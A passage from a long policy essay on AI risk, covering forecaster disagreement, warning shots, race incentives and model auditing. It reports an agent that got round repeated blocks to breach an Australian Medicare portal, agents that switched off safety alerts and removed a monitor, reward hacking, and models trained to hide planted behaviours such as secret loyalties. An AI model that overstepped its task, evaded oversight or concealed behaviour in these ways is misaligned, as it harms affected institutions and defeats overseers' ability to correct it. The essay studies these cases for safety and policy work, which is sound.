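By the same rule, if two such people agree on how likely the discovery is, finding out whether it happens will on average leave them as far apart as before, unless it reverses which of them is more worried. A question can generally bring them together only if they disagree about how likely its possible answers are, and these groups mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030. Even the alarming discovery would leave this sceptic at 3.37%, far below 20%.

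The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. People often discuss AI's economic effects and many of its capabilities, but evidence about these would have done little to change either group's views.

The institute also looked for more informative questions in a separate project from May 2022 to October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On the researchers' scale, a question scores 100% if its answer would be as informative as knowing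 whether AI will cause extinction by then.

| Question | Informativeness |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes, movement, internet access, housing or jobs? (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost above $5 million? (by 2050) | 1.59% |
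| Best of the popular questions on forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is an improvement, but the figure depends on eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities. Even the new questions were not very informative in absolute terms. The most informative question for these mostly sceptical forecasters was whether AI would kill a great many people, and a yes would come too late to prevent those deaths.

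Most of the 2023 questions will not be answered until 2030, when it will become clearer whose short-term forecasts were better. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that recent misalignment incidents and the apparent acceleration of AI progress had led a number of researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing development soon. But these people are closer to the concerned group than to the sceptics, so their change of mind is little evidence of whether the gap between the two groups has closed.

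Agreeing on the probability may also matter less than the gap between estimates suggests. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted in 2017 that there would never be a signal about AI that everyone accepted. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* was mostly about the arrival of AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, but people have since also applied it to the danger of AI.

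Yudkowsky began with an experiment from the 1960s. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. 75% of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If the three had acted independently, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

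In Yudkowsky's interpretation, each student looked around, saw calm faces and didn't want to seem foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but he thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant. He also doubted that experts would foresee the technology. Wilbur Wright, for instance, said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew in 1903.

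Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), questioning whether fear of embarrassment explains as much as he thought. A student who sees two calm neighbours may simply take their calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless, which is sensible if they might know something. She also argued that people often deal with dangers that have no alarm, as evidence and discussion accumulate, and that a paralysed group can start acting in other ways. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had confirmed that those chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica.

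The forecasting study gives Grace some support. Both groups said one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their peers had changed their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust would suggest that surprising new information had emerged, but it concedes that social pressure could also explain it.

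Yudkowsky was right that people would be able to dispute the warning signs of dangerous AI. OpenAI's agents switched off safety alerts, and the company can't say whether that reflects stubbornness or something worse. But Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, even though there was no agreement on what those incidents meant.

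## Could a smaller AI disaster supply the missing signal?

Britain went into lockdown in March 2020, one week after systematic hospital data reached the government's modellers. Many people who work on AI policy hope that a warning shot will lead governments to act on AI, as rising deaths and full wards led them to act on COVID-19. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. It might be a power cut caused by an AI agent, or an outbreak of a disease designed with a model's help.

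A power cut caused by AI would be less informative than the early COVID deaths were in 2020. Those deaths were an early part of the disaster that ministers feared, and modellers could use them to estimate how far the virus had spread. Nobody could use a power cut to estimate how close the world was to losing control of AI. Its main effect would be political, because it would give ministers a public reason to act on warnings they had already heard.

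### Eight conditions for a useful disaster

In August 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely enough to happen, and timely enough that people can still prevent the larger catastrophe afterwards. It has to be visceral, so that people feel it, and sudden, so that they don't gradually get used to it. It also has to be unexpected, since an event people had already predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.

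The other conditions concern the reaction. The public has to attribute the event to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. The event also has to cause a backlash against AI development, whereas some disasters would make people want more AI. Finally, somebody has to have a policy ready, with advocates well placed to get it adopted.

Two cyberattacks show that an incident can be technically serious without getting wide attention. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world took much notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never touched the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

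If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The true figure would probably be higher, because the conditions tend to go together. For example, a disaster that kills many people is both more visceral and more likely to cause a backlash. Governments also sometimes act when a condition or two is missing.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

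If a terrorist used an AI model to help design a virus that killed several million people, the disaster would be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected. But the signal might not be timely, because governments could spend the next two years fighting the disease while AI companies carried on much as before.

Attribution would be a bigger problem. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Even if investigators proved that somebody had made the new virus, its genome might show no trace of a model's help. The AI company might have a record of the conversations, but perhaps only if its safeguards had flagged them as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to block the terrorist may also have failed to flag anything. A careful terrorist could spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid company records by using an open model.

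The backlash could also fail. Doctors and vaccine developers would probably be using AI to fight the outbreak. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines AI companies responding that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. This response would have some merit, because better pandemic defences are worth having, but they would do nothing about loss of control over AI.

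Each step that has to succeed lowers the odds that the pandemic works as a warning shot. To use invented numbers, suppose investigators have a 50% chance of proving that the virus was artificial and a 40% chance of then tracing it to an AI model, and the public then has a 50% chance of turning against AI development. The pandemic would work as a warning shot 10% of the time, and it would take seven such pandemics to give a better than even chance that at least one worked.

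### The Medicare breach

A much milder event has already happened. In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers had an internal model, working as an agent, look up public spending on medicines. It ended up breaking into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for ways round the blocks and reached files that were not public. It also wrote files to the server.

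Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for public security tips | 83 |
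| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it did after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next four weeks are harder to excuse. The Australian government then added two more weeks, partly because the email went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. At the rate METR measured in November, AI time horizons nearly double in 97 days.

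The breach did little damage. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called OpenAI's delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). The government still responded within weeks, setting up a taskforce and, on 10 November, accepting all 18 of its recommendations. One of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. The government also plans AI safety legislation in 2027 and, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties".

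Measured against the eight conditions, the breach is almost the reverse of the imagined pandemic.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Hardly |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes, once Albanese announced it |
| Unexpected | Yes, for most people | Partly, since other agents had broken into systems that summer |
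| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Yes, because OpenAI admitted it |
| Backlash against AI development | Doubtful | Calls for rules, but not for a halt |
| Ready policy | Depends on preparation | Yes, in Australia |

Attribution was easy only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion in nearly three months. If OpenAI had not reported it, Australians might never have heard about the country's first such incident.

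### What caused the autumn's responses?

Albanese cited the breach as an example of why Australia needed AI standards, and said its lessons would inform the legislation. His government was already developing those standards, so the breach can't explain the whole law. It probably explains the proposed reporting rule, though, because the recommendation specifically mentions cyber incidents involving agents, and a company's 83-day silence is an obvious reason to want a deadline.

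The link is weaker in the United States. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The Medicare agent had also strayed beyond its task, and the summer's incidents may have made OpenAI stricter. But the direct evidence came from evaluations, which did not require anyone to be harmed. The setback for OpenAI was also modest, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

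In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Albanese announced the Medicare breach six days later, so news of it can't have prompted the calls, although OpenAI had known about the breach itself since August.

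Earlier incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, may have played a part. Cotra credits both the incidents and the apparent acceleration of AI progress with changing minds that month. Argument also mattered. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). At least some of the alarm therefore did not depend on a warning shot.

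By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none was law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

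The incidents, resignations and capability gains all came within a few months of one another, so it is very hard to tell how much each contributed to these proposals. Isolating the effect of the incidents would require a similar country that had heard about them but not about the rest, and no such country exists. Australia at least shows that a nearly harmless incident can produce a serious official response. But the measures its government agreed to consider were mostly reporting and oversight, which are far less demanding than slowing AI down.

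### Near misses can reassure

A warning shot that does little harm is a near miss, and people often draw the wrong lesson from those. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. They found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

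Both descriptions fit the Medicare breach. As Marles said, no patient's data leaked. But OpenAI told Services Australia, in an email quoted by Information Age, that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.

A near miss can reasonably make people feel safer if it shows that a defence works, as when a fire door stops a fire. In the Medicare case, no known defence stopped the agent once it was inside. The harm was small mainly because the portal held nothing very sensitive and the agent was only looking for statistics. An agent with the same access to a hospital's records could have done much more damage, so the breach gives little reason to feel safe.

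### Getting used to it

People may also stop paying attention if each incident is only slightly worse than the last. *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, predicts that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and that by the time they succeed it will be too late. It says the world had responded to earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". That description is less accurate for the autumn of 2026, when a government proposed a new regulator after an AI agent read some unpublished statistics.

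Their prediction is about later incidents, though, and a prime minister may not be interested in the tenth breach of a government website. Military robots are a discouraging example. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. The capture would once have seemed like science fiction, but it came after years of gradual steps and caused no worldwide alarm.

Habituation also weakens the hope that one of many warning shots will work. In the pandemic example, seven events with a 10% chance each gave a better than even chance of at least one success. If the public's growing indifference halves the chance with each event (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total chance of success stays below 19%, however many events there are.

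### When everyone is alarmed and still races

Even a smaller disaster that convinces everyone of the danger might not slow AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two rivals, such as the United States and China, to deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The first to deploy wins everything if the AI is safe, and both suffer equally if it isn't.

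Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the probability that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, then

leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first. The advantage of leading is π*V* − *I*, which doesn't depend on *D*.

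Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. A warning shot then convinces both sides that a catastrophe would cost 800 rather than 400.

| | Before the warning shot | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −10 | −90 |
| Follower's payoff | −80 | −160 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose from the race, and after the warning shot they expect to lose far more, but going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

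The warning shot can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own AI is safer. If each player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the advantage of leading from 110 to 150. This is a familiar argument in the industry. Tan notes, for example, that Amodei has justified building frontier AI partly as a way to influence the industry's safety standards.

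Tan's model assumes that when one player holds back, the other deploys, so restraint prevents nothing. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the rival might hold back too, and nobody gains or loses anything when both do, then holding back is the better choice only when the chance of the rival doing so is above 87.5% before the warning shot, or above about 44% after it. The size of the catastrophe matters again once restraint might be mutual. A warning shot that both sides see could also make each more confident that the other will stop.

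Tan discusses a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas this race is under way. That fairly describes 2026, but rivals in a race can still make agreements if they can check on each other. A warning shot might also persuade both sides that AI is less likely to be safe, which reduces the expected prize. If π falls from 80% to 50% in the example, the advantage of leading drops from 70 to 40, though the players still race.

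According to Tan, a warning shot will be effective only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One way is to make the leader deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the AI lacks an independent safety certificate. In the model, the deposit that fully corrects the incentives is twice what the catastrophe would cost each side. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments. Another way to change the payoffs is to share the prize. If the two sides split it equally, neither gains by being first.

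The September calls for a slowdown fit this model fairly well. People caught in such a race would want somebody to restrain all of them at once, and in November Amodei asked for legislation. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would also change the payoffs, by making developers pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But a company pays such damages only after the harm, and nobody can collect them after an extinction, so Tan wants the money paid in advance. A US law would also do little to restrain a Chinese rival.

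### Crises and prepared policies

Changing the payoffs takes legislation or a treaty, and governments have often adopted both after a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson et al., Chatham House, 2026) compares the aftermath of three crises.

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tightened banking rules through the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III international capital standards. They acted fairly quickly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and because all the major economies were suffering at once. In 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 did far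 more harm than WannaCry but led to hardly any lasting international arrangements. Chatham House attributes this partly to disputes over the virus's origins, politicised expertise and governments blaming one another.

The three crises suggest that a disaster's scale matters less than whether people agree on its cause and have institutions ready to respond. Three cases are too few to prove this, especially since the researchers chose them for their differences. If it is right, an AI-assisted pandemic would be a poor warning shot, because people would dispute its origin. The Medicare breach looks more like WannaCry. The breach had a clear cause and affected one country, and the reforms so far are national.

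Chatham House argues that governments should therefore draft agreements before they need them. An American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, was ready years before countries had the political will to adopt it. Once they had that will, in 2016, they could agree relatively quickly on what became the Kigali Amendment. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, gives AI safety advocates the same advice, based on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that opportunities for major policy change are brief and unpredictable.

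A crisis can lead a government to adopt a bad policy that was already prepared. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks to do it even though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. After an AI disaster, a government might adopt a ready plan for a national race to build more powerful AI just as easily as a plan to slow down. Chatham House concedes that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance.

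Preparation can make some of the eight conditions more likely to be met. Attribution, for example, is easier if investigators are able to trace an attack to a model. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically in circumstances defined in advance, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its operations. These powers would have helped Australia only after 10 September, because its government didn't know before then that there was anything to ask about. They work best together with a duty to report.

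Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a much more ambitious measure, an "Off Switch". This is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that countries would need to stop dangerous AI development together, including ways to monitor the specialised chips it depends on. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who don't should want the ability to call one. Their argument is persuasive about timing, because nobody could build such machinery in the few weeks after a disaster. But the machinery would be expensive and intrusive, and governments that doubt the danger may not want to pay for it in advance.

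Some governments have begun to prepare. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian commentary site. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study, rated how well governments could respond to various AI crises. It found that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency without special preparation, but much less of a loss-of-control emergency. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated, and a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. The researchers consider these results tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had identified, each at most twice. They also note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves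 out emerging risks more than two years away, which gives the officials who rely on it little reason to start preparing for them.

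## What can be learned about AI in advance that could not be learned about past crises?

People who expected advanced AI to arrive gradually hoped that governments would learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. A few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that governments had had these opportunities with the virus and had mostly wasted them.

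Before COVID-19, decision-makers had experience of SARS, a related virus, but they didn't allow for differences such as spread by people without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the epidemic grew in China, but most of them failed to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. People were still comparing COVID-19 to flu in March. Krakovna expected the same with AI, with those who urge early action looking panicky and those who dismiss the danger looking prudent. She wasn't sure that a gradual arrival of advanced AI would be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved.

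Krakovna took her definition of "gradual" from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. Under this definition, a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy is growing much more slowly than that, so by this measure the gradual takeoff has not begun. Krakovna later said that the closest parallel to it was the world's general readiness for a pandemic before 2020.

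### Shah and Barnett reply

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, thought AI would be easier to manage than COVID-19. Most institutions had taken about two months to act on the virus, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for COVID-19, but he thought it would be more than fast enough for AI because he expected decision-makers to have several years. He also thought prevention was more realistic for AI, since developers can decline to deploy a dangerous system, whereas nobody can stop every new virus from appearing. He expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful, even though the effects would change dramatically, so researchers could find the causes in weaker systems.

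Shah had also suggested that COVID-19 brought more novel problems than AI would. Another commenter was astonished, since advanced AI would be completely unprecedented. Shah replied that he meant AI as people would understand it about two years before the point of no return, after which action can no longer prevent the catastrophe. But he conceded that governments had also failed at familiar problems during the pandemic, and that novelty couldn't excuse those failures. Krakovna disputed his point about prevention, because safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals make pandemics less likely.

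Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic was a better model for a sudden arrival of AI than for a gradual one. In early 2020 it took careful analysis to show that the virus was worse than seasonal flu, but he expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars are to anyone who goes outside. One reply argued that the pandemic was hardly sudden, since swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had come before it. Krakovna agreed that AI's economic effects would be obvious but doubted that people would draw the right conclusion from them. She imagined the owner of a household robot deciding that fears about AI must be overblown because the robot wasn't trying to take over the world.

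### How the predictions have fared

So far, Shah has been right about time. In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. Australia's government took less than seven weeks from announcing the Medicare breach to accepting its taskforce's recommendations. These responses were about as fast as those to COVID-19, but the delay matters less with AI. In two months, an epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 33,000-fold, while AI time horizons grow about 1.5-fold at METR's latest doubling time. This comparison somewhat understates the danger of delay with AI, because a 1.5-fold gain could matter a great deal if it took a model past the point where it could do serious harm.

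His prediction about causes has also held up fairly well. In the 2020 discussion he mentioned an AI system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but learned to go round in circles collecting turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. If OpenAI's benign explanation is right, the agent that removed a monitor to match a reference program made a similar mistake, following the literal terms of its task at the expense of its purpose. Researchers had known about this kind of failure for a decade and still hadn't eliminated it.

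One commenter worried that people might be able to solve problems only after encountering them. Shah answered that this depends on how broadly people describe a problem. If they treat the boat's circling as a bug in one game, they learn nothing about other systems, but if they conclude only that AI sometimes fails to benefit people, their description covers every future problem without giving them any idea how to fix one.

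Barnett and Krakovna seem to have been right on different points. Few people now deny that AI is having large effects, but plenty deny that it could cause a catastrophe. Krakovna also warned that people react badly to exponential trends, and Todd's review of AI forecasts supports her.

Krakovna's pessimism about institutions looks somewhat too strong, and she later qualified it. She noted in a comment that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they could improve with practice. The improvement was uneven, though. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant for fear of "cancelling Christmas", and both Britain and Canada introduced travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. California shows similar learning about AI. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies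 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom's September order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

### Running the same model twice

A researcher with access to an AI model can run thousands of copies, change one detail of the task for half of them, and see what difference the change makes. But nobody can rerun March 2020 with an earlier lockdown, so Knock and colleagues had to simulate one. A bank regulator can calculate what each bank would lose if house prices fell by a third, but can't copy the banking system to see what happens when Lehman Brothers fails.

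The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this makes AI far easier to study than people. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. But researchers who see a model attempt blackmail, for example, can try many variations of the situation to find what leads to it, often at little cost, and then check whether a change in training makes such attempts rarer. Ethical limits might also apply to experiments on AI if it turns out to deserve moral concern.

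Experiments of this kind could help explain the ambiguous incidents at OpenAI. Researchers could give 1,000 copies of the agent the same migration task with a reference program that lacked the monitor, and another 1,000 copies the task with a reference program that lacked an unimportant component. Comparing how often each group removed the component its reference program lacked would help distinguish over-persistence from a tendency to avoid oversight. Getting the same comparison from accidents would take much longer. The main difficulty is that an agent might recognise the experiment and behave differently.

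OpenAI has tried to reduce that difficulty by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. To forecast how the new model would behave, another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers checked the forecast after each release by making the same count in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

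When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some of the categories. On those categories, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

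A 21-fold error is large, but OpenAI could measure it and look for its cause. Williams and colleagues traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Rare behaviour is harder to detect in advance. If a model does something terrible in one conversation in 10 million, a sample of 1.3 million conversations has only about a 12% chance of including even one case. On a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for predicting real behaviour from a test: the sample has to be large enough, the test inputs have to resemble real use, and good behaviour on the test has to extend beyond the particular items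 in it. Replaying real conversations mainly helps with the second.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can also measure how good their tests are by deliberately giving a model a flaw and seeing whether an investigator finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version secretly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

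Some versions learned their behaviour from thousands of example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first many confessed when asked, which a model that was hiding something might not do. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. That gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set of tools got 16 runs on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set.

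| Investigation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best tool | 58.0% |
| Best tool, models trained on documents, weaker training against confession | 86.6% |
| Average over all tools, models trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second AI model write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Another tool made the suspect model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator thought to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, but rarely found it by chatting.

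Looking inside the models helped less than these methods. One technique, which altered a model's internal workings to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports.

The experiment measured how often audits missed flaws, whereas British officials had no such measurement for their COVID surveillance in February 2020. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that the audit never reports a flaw that isn't there. If it misses 42% of real flaws, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. If it misses 78%, as the average tool did on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8%.

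The assumption about false reports is generous. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew this, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident in training, and that nobody knows which of their models best resembles future systems. But a more capable investigator might do better. In an earlier experiment, three of four teams of human investigators found a hidden objective.

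### The test that nobody can run safely

An auditor can plant a secret loyalty in a weak model, but can't safely test a powerful one by giving it a real chance to seize control, because there may be no second attempt if it does. Researchers therefore have to train and test a model in situations where misbehaviour is harmless, then trust it to behave where misbehaviour would be catastrophic. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

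He doesn't think this is hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them even if the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed astronauts on the moon at the first attempt. A model also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. If it does so once, that is some evidence that the methods work, although each more capable model brings new risks.

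But models become harder to test safely as they improve. A model good enough at hacking is dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security, and one good enough at manipulation is dangerous to talk to at length. Ministers in 2020, by contrast, could not run experiments on the epidemic, but they could watch what the virus did in Wuhan and Italy before it overwhelmed their own hospitals.

If Shah is right that stronger models go wrong for the same reasons as weaker ones, experiments on today's models are a good guide to future ones. They are a much poorer guide if a stronger model behaves well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, since no amount of good behaviour in safe tests would rule that out.

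### Rules that produce evidence

Most experiments on the newest models require the companies' cooperation, and the public learns the results only if somebody publishes them. Casper and colleagues want governments to require more cooperation and more publication. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules reduce the uncertainty.

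One proposal lists 15 goals, including registration of new models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By its count, the European Union fully met nine in February 2025. Britain and the United States each met one, by having a government institute for AI.

Without such rules, companies have a reason to avoid writing down what they know. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may help the other side in court. They suggest letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that having no documents would also be a liability. None of the seven jurisdictions they studied had done this.

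Process rules are also easier to get roughly right. Regulators often decide which models to cover by their training cost or the computing power used to train them, which are crude measures of danger. A mistake could be serious if crossing the threshold triggers a ban, but if it triggers registration, the worst result is usually unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that paperwork leads to heavier regulation by saying that legislators would go further only if the evidence persuaded them. This is reasonable, but the line between process rules and heavier regulation isn't always clear. For example, if a company must pass an outside test before releasing a model, that process rule becomes close to a ban when the company fails.

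### California tries it

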